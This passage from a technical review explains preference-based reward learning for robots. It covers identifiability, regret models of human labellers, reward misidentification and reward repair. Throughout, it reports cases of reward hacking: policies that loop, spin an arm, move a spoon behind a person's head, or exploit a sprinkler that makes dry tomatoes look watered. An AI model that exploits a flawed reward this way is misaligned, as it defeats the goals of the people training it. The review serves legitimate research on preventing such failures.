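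Labels from language models, like programmed labels, are therefore evidence about the training method. MAPL shows that a few hundred noisy comparisons on well-chosen criteria can contain enough information to teach a robot dog to walk. To learn whether people could supply that information, researchers would have to show human raters videos of the same 500 pairs, train a policy on their answers and score it on the full ten-term reward.

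## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a reward

More labels would probably improve most of the policies described so far. But some different rewards predict the same answer for every possible pair of clips, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. A reward is identifiable if enough data would single it out. Training a robot doesn't require an identifiable reward, as long as the same policies are best under all the rewards that fit the labels equally well.

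### Two rewards with the same best policy

Consider a robot with three states: lying, kneeling and standing. From lying, it can stay or kneel. From kneeling, it can stay, lie down or stand up. Standing up earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move earns nothing, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Potential-based shaping, the harmless kind of reward shaping described earlier, turns a reward $R$ into a new reward $R'$:

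$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ must be 0 in states that end the episode. Suppose it is 2 for lying, 5 for kneeling and 0 for standing.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay lying | 0 | −0.2 |
| Lying to kneeling | 0 | 2.5 |
| Stay kneeling | 0 | −0.5 |
| Kneeling to lying | 0 | −3.2 |
| Kneeling to standing | 10 | 5 |

The shaped reward gives the robot a bonus for getting to its knees, so it learns sooner that this is a good move. The robot can't accumulate this bonus by bobbing up and down, because it loses 3.2 when it lies down again. Starting from lying, a robot that gets straight up has a return of 9 under the original reward and 7 under the shaped one, while a robot that never gets up has returns of 0 and −2. Every return from lying falls by 2, the potential of that state, so policies rank in the same order under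 both rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward would go undetected even with unlimited data. They assume the labeller judges by the discounted sum of rewards, and either always picks the larger sum (noiseless) or makes mistakes at the rate given by the Bradley-Terry formula (noisy). Each pair consists of either fragments, which can start anywhere, or whole trajectories from the start of an episode.

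| Labels | Changes the labels cannot detect | Are the best policies safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, fragments | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy, whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states; rewards for moves the robot can never reach | Yes |
| Noiseless, fragments | Multiplying every reward by a positive number; rewards for impossible moves; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
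| Noiseless, whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states; multiplying by a positive number; rewards for unreachable moves; possibly other changes | Not always |

A labeller who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information than one who never does, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two clips are in total reward. If the labeller prefers one clip 73% of the time, that clip's total is higher by 1. Without mistakes, the comparisons show only which total is higher.

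*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates what noiseless comparisons can't determine with a choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action earns 0, and the gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better action, but if the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. A noiseless labeller ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so its labels can't show which action is better.

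Noisy labels could in theory distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9, but this would be impractical at this scale because it would take tens of thousands of answers about the same pair. The labeller would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 answers with a prize of 11, and about once in 8,000 with a prize of 9.

This limit applies to the perfect programmed labeller used in most robot experiments, because that labeller is noiseless. The limit probably matters little for simulated walkers, whose actions have mostly predictable effects. When nothing depends on chance, a complete ranking of trajectories from each starting state is enough to identify the best one.

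Comparing clips of a fixed length can fail to identify the best policy even when the labels contain no noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves this with examples like the following, which uses invented numbers. A robot can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 3, or in two steps with equal penalties. The two-step route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 1, but worse if each has a penalty of 2. A noiseless labeller who compares single steps prefers the step with the smaller penalty in both cases, so the labels are the same and cannot show which route is better.

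Comparing the whole two-step route with the one-step route would answer this. Skalse and colleagues allow such comparisons between fragments of different lengths, and even between a single step and an empty fragment. Robot experiments normally use clips of equal length, so their labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. The reassuring result for noisy fragments therefore applies to a wider set of comparisons than raters actually make. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits to future work.

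Comparisons of fragments can, however, reveal shaping. Suppose one clip shows the three-state robot rising to its knees and another shows it staying on the floor. Under the original reward both clips total 0, so the labeller has no preference. Under the shaped reward the totals are 2.5 and −0.2, and the labeller prefers the first clip 94% of the time. Most people would also prefer the first clip, even if they only wanted the robot to stand up.

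### People seem to judge more than the reward inside the clip

The standard training method assumes that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside the clips. A person who prefers the kneeling robot is probably also thinking about what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare segment regret instead. When actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, it is

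$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$, $s_0$ is the first state in the segment and $s_T$ the last. Regret measures how much of the return available at the start the robot has thrown away by the end. It enters the same logistic formula as partial return, with lower regret preferred:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)}$$

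In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Each of two segments lasts two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. In one segment the agent walks straight towards the goal, which is the best it can do, so its regret is 0. In the other it walks away from the goal, wasting two steps and needing two more to get back, so its regret is 4. A model based on partial return predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, while one based on regret predicts that 98% will choose the segment that approaches the goal.

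If an action's outcome depends on chance, regret is the sum of $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the segment, where the optimal advantage $A^*$ is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. This version measures the quality of decisions regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

#### Evidence from human labels

The researchers tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and an ordinary move lost one or two. The instructions gave the points in dollars. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

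Regret predicted the labels better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, so they were responding to more than the points collected.

The advantage is modest. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. Neither model comes close to predicting every choice, though some of the remaining error is unavoidable because no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

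With roughly 180 labels or more, the regret and partial-return models both always led to policies that scored above 0.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected extra pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a random policy.

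The participants in the van experiment knew the point values and had practised the task, so they had a fair idea of what the van should do next. Robot raters may know much less. Christiano and colleagues told theirs to judge only what the clip shows, which amounts to asking for partial return. The researchers who ran the van experiment expect instructions and interfaces to affect how people choose, so a finding about how people choose in one task may not hold in another.

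#### What regret labels identify

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited regret labels identify the best policies, whether or not the labels contain noise. The proof has three steps:

1. A segment made up entirely of best actions has zero regret, and every other segment has positive regret. The best segments therefore come top in the ranking.
2. Any reward that fits the labels perfectly must produce the same ranking, with the same segments at the top.
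3. The actions in those segments are exactly the ones that a best policy can take, so both rewards have the same best policies.

The result covers the policies but leaves much of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that even someone who knew the optimal advantages exactly could not detect shaping, or changes that move reward between an action's chance outcomes without altering the average. Suppose a robot lands half of its jumps. A reward of 10 for a landing and −10 for a fall then has the same average as a reward of 0 for both. On a floor where the robot lands 90% of its jumps, the first reward averages 8 and the second still averages 0. The choice between the two rewards, which made no difference on the old floor, can therefore change the best policy on the new one. A reward model that scores only the current state and action avoids this particular ambiguity, because it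 cannot give different rewards to different outcomes.

The regret model also assumes that the labeller knows the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A learning algorithm that uses the real layout, and is designed as if the person knew it too, will infer that something on the left is valuable.

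Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r_t + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the labeller's own estimate of future reward and may be wrong. Training fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so that $r$ represents the labeller's goals without the mistaken beliefs, which go into $V$. They prove that this recovers the labeller's goals under fairly general assumptions. The method also works if labellers judge by partial return, $\sum_t r_t$ alone.

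The method needs many labels. On a grid with 25 squares, it took about 15,000 comparisons from a simulated person to learn the reward with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended on the same square, because the estimates of future reward then cancel out. That shortcut would be hard to use with a walking robot, because two clips almost never end in the same state.

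### The reward model may learn an advantage function

Most robot experiments still train the reward model as if people compared partial returns. Knox and colleagues ask what it learns if people actually compare regret. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training accepts any numbers whose sums predict people's choices, and never checks that the numbers are rewards.
2. If people judge by regret, the sums that predict their choices are sums of optimal advantages.
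3. With enough labels, the model therefore approximates the optimal advantage function, apart from an arbitrary constant.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm then treats those advantages as rewards.

The mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. In every state, the best action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a policy gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action. Exact advantages are also a shaped version of the original reward, with $V^*$ as the potential. For the three-state robot, $V^*$ is 9 for lying and 10 for kneeling, which gives the first column of numbers below.

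| Move | Exact advantage | Advantage plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay lying | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lying to kneeling | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay kneeling | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Kneeling to lying | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Kneeling to standing | 0 | 1.5 |

With exact advantages as the reward, the robot can choose the best move by its immediate reward, without looking ahead. Knox and colleagues confirmed that this speeds up learning. On 100 small grid tasks, the standard algorithm Q-learning learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 artificial labels than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages.

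#### How an approximate advantage fails

The last column of the table adds 1.5 to every value, which does not change the labels on clips of equal length. Getting straight up now returns 2.85 (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5), while any policy that never stands up returns 6. The robot can stay on the floor or bob up and down for the whole episode, and either earns a higher return than finishing the task.

Knox and colleagues traced such failures to loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began. In tasks without discounting, a policy can gain by repeating a loop with a positive total reward and never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the policy tries to finish even when it should keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the researchers compared training a policy on the learned function as a reward with taking the action to which the same function gave the highest value.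 The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better.

Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem. These clips give the learned values a fixed zero point, but in the experiments the learned value of the best action was still not exactly 0 in every state.

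A constant shift in the reward does no harm in walking benchmarks with fixed-length episodes, but errors that vary from one movement to another still can. Walking repeats the same movements, so a reward model that overrates one clumsy movement can give more total reward for repeating it than for walking well.

In this study, a program assigned all the labels based on regret, and all the tasks were grids. There is also some evidence from robots, from the arm experiments by Taranovic and colleagues, where a program labelled clips by a criterion close to regret. The Preference Transformer, which used what it learned as a reward, still succeeded in most attempts with 500 labels.

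#### When value becomes reward

The learned reward can be much less accurate if people judge a clip by where it ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study labellers who judge by bootstrapped return while the reward model assumes partial return. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the model learns exactly the value of each state, plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of value and reward.

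Potential-based shaping penalizes the robot for leaving a good state, whereas a model that has learned value as reward gives the robot that reward again at every step it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues show the harm with three states: a waiting area with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward, say 20. Attempts to leave the waiting area rarely succeed, say 1% of the time. From the stepping stone the agent can stay or move on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the waiting area. Always moving on gives an average reward of 0.19 per step, the best possible.

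Now suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. Always moving on earns 0.21 per step under the learned reward, and staying on the stone earns 1. The trained agent therefore stays there and collects −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing in any fixed share of value causes this failure if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

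A similar failure occurred in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained on a learned reward stopped at the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Running tasks are less prone to this failure because a good stride earns reward immediately and the robot can repeat it at once. The risk is greater in tasks where the robot must stand up, or grasp an object and finish.

It is unclear whether people more often reward improvement or a good final position. The correlation test in the van experiment can't separate the two because it combined the values of the first and last states into one number.

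### Does this explain why human labels can train faster?

Regret may explain why policies sometimes learn faster from human labels than from the default reward. If raters prefer clips that show progress, the reward model rewards progress, and the policy can learn before it earns the default reward. The 2017 result on the driving game Enduro fits this explanation well.

Regret is a weaker explanation for the robot results. Human labels may have done better on Ant because of written instructions that put standing upright first, and the early lead of the crowd's labels may have come from ties. Regret can't explain why 1400 programmed labels slightly outperformed the true reward in 2017, since the program only added up the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that people's choices reflect future reward, but the clearest claim of reward shaping in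 those experiments concerns the programmed labels, so it isn't evidence about people's choices.

Shaping also explains only faster learning. A well-shaped reward has the same best policies as the original, so it can't improve on the score of a reference policy that is already optimal. It also doesn't explain why the crowd-trained walkers fell behind after labelling stopped.

A direct test would have the same robot clips labeled by people, by a program that compares partial returns, and by a program that compares regret. The regret program could use the reference policy's value function in place of $V^*$. If the human labels matched the regret labels more closely than the partial-return labels, and both sets trained policies faster than the partial-return labels did, robot data would support the explanation.

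### When the logistic formula is wrong

Even people who judge by the right quantity may not make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The link function converts a difference in return into a probability of choice, and it is usually logistic. Suppose a labeller's true link is linear, so that the probability of preferring the better clip rises from 50% by 10 percentage points for each point of difference, up to 100%. A difference of 2 then gives 70% and a difference of 4 gives 90%. Under the logistic formula, these rates imply differences of 0.85 and 2.2, so the second difference appears 2.6 times as large as the first when it is only twice as large. Such distortions can change how the learned reward trades speed against effort.

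*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a method that does not require a particular link function. The method makes a small random change to the policy's weights, runs both versions, and has evaluators judge which did better, using a majority vote if there are several judgments. If the changed version wins, the weights move in the direction of the change. Otherwise they move in the opposite direction. The method has no reward model and never estimates how much better one version is.

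Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may not be the best policy. The proof assumes that the better clip is always more likely to be chosen, that the link function is smooth and symmetric, and that the policy's return changes smoothly with its weights.

They tested it on HalfCheetah and Hopper with programmed labellers that used either a logistic or a linear link. All policies started from an imitation of expert behaviour. The other methods below assume a logistic link. The figures are average final returns over 50 runs.

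| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1588.9 | 1541.7 | 3054.7 | 3006.1 |
| ZPG, which also estimates the size of the difference | 1733.5 | 1345.6 | 3078.8 | 2830.8 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 8.7 | −37.0 | 194.7 | 195.0 |

The comparison with ZPG is the most useful because ZPG changes the policy's weights in much the same way as Sign-SZPO, but uses the logistic formula to estimate how much better one version is. When the labels followed a linear link instead, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Sign-SZPO's return fell by 3% and 2%, which is within the margin of error. The linear labels therefore contained enough information to train a good policy, and ZPG's return probably fell because it applied the logistic formula to them. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the logistic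 formula was correct, so ignoring the size of the difference may reduce the return a little.

The experiment shows little about how a wrong link affects the usual method, a reward model with PPO, because that method did badly even when the link was correct. Its policies ended up worse than the imitation policy they started from, although their learned reward kept rising. Each method received only one new pair of trajectories between policy updates, which is probably far too little for a reward model. Training a reward model with the usual number of labels under both links would show how much the logistic assumption matters for the policies in the earlier experiments.

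## Reward models that predict labels well and train bad policies

The reward models in Zhang and Ying's experiment learned from very few labels, so it is not very surprising that they trained bad policies. But a reward model can also learn from tens of thousands of labels, predict new labels almost perfectly and still train a policy that fails. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification and study it in three robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

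In Reacher, a task from the 2017 experiments, an arm must move its tip to a target. Feeding and Itch Scratching come from Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that care for people. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers first trained a reference policy on the true reward, the benchmark's own formula. They then recorded it acting at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced 324 recordings ranging from expert to aimless. A program labeled all 52,326 pairs of recordings by comparing their true returns. The reward model's inputs included everything that the true reward depends on. The researchers fitted the reward model once, then trained a new policy on it for a million steps without adding labels. They measured the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other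 recordings.

The results below are averages of three runs. Each pair of figures gives the new policy first and the reference policy second.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

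More labels helped on Feeding, where 780 labels gave a success rate of only 5.7%, but they helped little on Reacher. Increasing the number of Reacher labels from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% and the success rate from 5.3% to 10.0%, but the true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

### The reward was wrong, not the policy training

A policy can fail because its learned reward is wrong, or because training never found the behaviour that the reward favours. Scoring the new policy and the reference policy with the learned reward separates these explanations. If training were at fault, the reference policy, which behaves better, would score higher than the new one. On Reacher, the reference policy scores 3.4 and the new policy 45.0, so the fault is in the learned reward, which rates the worse behaviour higher.

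The failure on HalfCheetah was in policy training. With 52,326 labels, the new policy's true return was 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the reference policy. The learned reward also favoured the reference policy, by 816.0 to 190.6, so longer or better-tuned training on the same reward would probably have helped. With 7,140 labels, the policy reached 86% of the reference return. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

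The check needs a reference policy, so it can't be used on a task without a reward formula. A recording of a person steering the robot well could replace the reference policy.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins as fast as it can, even though the reward model correctly ranked folded arms below arms that reached the target. The cause was a small bonus for joint speed, which the reward model learned from recordings in which fast-moving states had slightly higher rewards than slow ones.

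A hypothetical example shows why a slight bonus is enough. Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 per step for each unit of joint speed, and speeds in the recordings stay below 5. The bonus then stays below 0.05 per step and rarely changes which recording scores higher. But an arm spinning at 100 units gets a bonus of 1 per step, which can outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The labels provide no evidence against this bonus because no recording shows an arm spinning that fast.

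On Feeding, the reward model confused a signed distance with an absolute one. Nearly every recording approaches the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction almost always brought it closer. If positions in front of the mouth are negative, the two rules compare as follows:

| Position of the spoon | True distance reward | Reward learned from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
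| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind it | −20 | +20 |

These figures are simplified, but the researchers found the same pattern when they measured how the learned reward changes with each input. A correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

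The scratching robot made the same mistake about distance. Its reward model had also learned to reward moving two of the arm's joints, so the robot held the tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles.

### What makes misidentification worse

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and on motor effort. The reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Doing the same on Feeding did not help, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

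Tien and colleagues found that label noise can make a policy worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. They tried flawed programmed labellers like those in *B-Pref*, one of which mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, mostly close ones. The reward model trained on its labels was at least as accurate on the test pairs as the one trained on perfect labels, but its policy did far worse. Adding more labels with the same share of errors made the policy worse still. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

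Larger reward networks did not reliably solve the problem either. Performance rose steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest set of labels. On Reacher with the same number of labels, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

The researchers also used EPIC to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true one. EPIC is a distance that ignores reward shaping and is 0 for equivalent rewards. The distance depends on the behaviour on which the two rewards are compared.

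| Reward model | Distance on the labelled recordings | Distance on behaviour from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network matched the true reward more closely on the recordings but less closely on the behaviour that policy training produced. Noisy labels had the same effect, though the differences are small. A test set drawn from the recordings can't measure the error on the behaviour that training produces, so the worse reward model can score higher on it.

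The clearest failure occurred when the researchers gave the reward model no information about what happened to the food. The Feeding policy then succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had that information. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the food information. The policy only has to move the spoon well, but the reward model has to identify what made one recording better than another. Without the food information, it relied on a joint angle and other irrelevant inputs.

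The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, even though both reward models had full information. The most likely reason is a larger reward network. If so, the main Feeding result is partly due to the settings and is not an unavoidable consequence of learning from comparisons.

In Itch Scratching, more labels, larger networks and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model already had all the measurements needed to work this out, yet performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input that indicated a successful scratch. Part of the difficulty is therefore learning a rule with several conditions, and comparing whole recordings helps little with that.

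### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show mathematically how an accurate reward model can train a bad policy, a problem they call error-regret mismatch. They define the error of a learned reward $\hat R$ as its average distance from the true reward $R$ over the training data $D$:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\max R - \min R}\right]$$

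Their measure of policy regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

Suppose a robot chooses between a good action with a true reward of 1 and a bad action with a true reward of 0. The bad action makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model scores the good action correctly but gives the bad one 10. Its average error is only 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 10, or 0.01, and its ranking would differ from a perfect labeller's on only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs. But a policy trained to maximise the learned reward always picks the bad action, so its regret is 1.

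A smaller error would rule this out. The bad action only looks better if the reward model overrates it by more than 1, which produces an average error above 0.001. In general, Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below a chosen limit $L$ if the error is less than

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\max J - \min J}{\max R - \min R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and $\min D(s,a)$ is the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination of state and action. If the robot in the example faces the same choice at every step, the terms with $\gamma$, $J$ and $R$ reduce to $1/\sqrt2$. With $L = 1$, the bound is 0.0007, close to the exact limit of 0.001.

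The guarantee holds, but the error it permits depends on how often the rarest combination of posture, speed and torque appears in the data. A walking robot has so many of these combinations that some will hardly ever appear, so the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

In practice, people choose an acceptable error before collecting data. The proof shows that, for any such error, a dataset is unsafe if some bad policy stays within situations that make up a smaller share of the data than that error. A reward model can overrate everything in those situations and still have an acceptable error overall. With an acceptable error of 0.01, if there are a hundred bad policies and no two share a state-action pair, every dataset is unsafe, because at least one policy's pairs make up no more than 1% of the data. The researchers extend these negative results to reward models trained on comparisons.

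#### Keeping the policy close to the data

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from the one that produced the data, $\pi_0$. With the usual penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a weight of $\lambda$, the best policy for a single choice is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\big(\hat R(a)/\lambda\big)$$

In the example, $\pi_0$ takes the bad action 0.1% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy takes it 89% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 8%, so a strong enough penalty protects against this reward model. But if the bad action had been half as common in the data, a reward model could overrate it by 20 with the same average error of 0.01. The policy would then take it 87% of the time even with the doubled penalty.

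Fluri and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty weight removes the problem for all data. When the reward model is learned from comparisons and the policy is trained with a KL penalty, training is unsafe if every situation has some bad action that $\pi_0$ takes rarely enough. They also show that if the data covers everything and the error is low enough, a policy trained with the penalty does better than $\pi_0$, unless $\pi_0$ is already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty.

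Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty. They trained a network to tell the labelled recordings apart from the new policy's behaviour, and subtracted its estimate of how far the policy had strayed from the recordings from the reward. None of the four weights they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The policy learned behaviour that the fixed network also misjudged, and performed worse than without the penalty. The researchers still expect that another form of penalty could work.

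#### How likely is the worst case?

Lukas Fluri stresses in a summary of the proofs that they describe the worst case. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests. The spinning arm and the misplaced spoon show that ordinary training sometimes produces such a reward model, but three tasks are too few to establish how often.

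A mistake in the reward model may also have little effect on the trained policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that earned more than average. It proves that an output has a negligible effect on training if its learned reward is low, or if the initial policy hardly ever produces it. In the two-action example, the policy rarely tries the bad action at first, so training might end before the policy comes to favour it. An error can even help if it gives a low score to mediocre behaviour at which the policy would otherwise stall.

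The spinning arm is a less favourable case because the policy can reach fast spinning without having to find it by chance. Joint speed can increase gradually, and each small increase earns a little more learned reward.

### Wider data and stated reasons

Wider data coverage addresses this problem directly. If the bad action made up 10% of the data, a reward model with an average error of 0.01 could overrate it by at most 0.1, and the policy would choose correctly.

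But it is hard to know in advance what the data should cover, because a dataset can contain every level of skill and still miss a behaviour that a particular reward model overrates. Tien and colleagues' recordings already ranged from random to expert behaviour, and recordings from successive stages of a policy's training worked no better. Neither set of recordings was designed to include a folded arm spinning at high speed.

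Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested another approach, getting more information from each comparison, with a simulated arm that must pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training clips the larger cube was always red, so the labels fitted a preference for either red or large cubes. A standard reward model predicted 98.0% of labels correctly on similar scenes and 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. When the model worked from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so it had mostly learned to reward picking up the red cube.

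The ReCouPLe method attaches a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. Training makes the part of the representation along that direction account for the preference, and penalises differences in the rest. When trained on two tasks in which the larger cube had different colours, ReCouPLe predicted 82.0% of labels correctly after the swap, compared with 60.0% for a standard reward model trained on both tasks.

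Increasing labels from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard reward model, because every new label had the same ambiguity. ReCouPLe reached 91.3%. It kept most of its advantage when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons.

A program supplied both the labels and the reasons, and on the cube tasks every reason named the right feature. People might give vague or mistaken reasons. But a person watching Reacher could easily say "it gets closer to the target" without having seen the arm spin, and that reason might be enough to remove the bonus for joint speed.

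### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, don't learn the whole reward from comparisons. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. Each round has four steps:

1. A policy trains on the hand-written reward plus the current correction.
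2. A program records this policy and a comparison policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A labeller compares recordings of the trained policy with recordings of the comparison policy.
4. The correction trains again on all the labels so far.

The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever the current reward makes the policy do, including any behaviour it wrongly favours.

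A label often leaves open how to correct the reward. Suppose the hand-written reward gives one recording 10 and another 6, but the labeller prefers the second. The correction could add more than 4 to the second or subtract more than 4 from the first. PBRR favours subtraction, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by overrating something. It adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

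$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The penalty weighted by $\lambda_1$ discourages corrections to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The penalty weighted by $\lambda_2$ discourages changes to the preferred recording in pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly. Both weights shrink as labels accumulate, so the labels can eventually override the assumption behind these penalties.

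The researchers tested PBRR on four benchmarks with known faults in their hand-written rewards. None of them is a robot-control task.

| Benchmark | Fault in the hand-written reward | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost, so restrictions stay strict even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
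| Motorway merging | Pays for average speed, so automated cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

A program labelled the pairs by their true returns, with Bradley-Terry noise. The learning curves are scaled so that 0 is the comparison policy and 1 is a policy trained on the true reward. PBRR finished above the comparison policy on all four benchmarks. After two rounds of labels, it was well ahead of every alternative except on the traffic task, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. When the researchers later raised the number of runs per method from three to nine, PBRR's lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on each benchmark except traffic.

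On the tomato task, the true reward is given for the first visit to each tomato, and recordings with more visits always won their comparisons. After 1,800 labels, the reward model learned from scratch instead rewarded every step spent on a tomato square, so the policy went to one tomato and stayed there.

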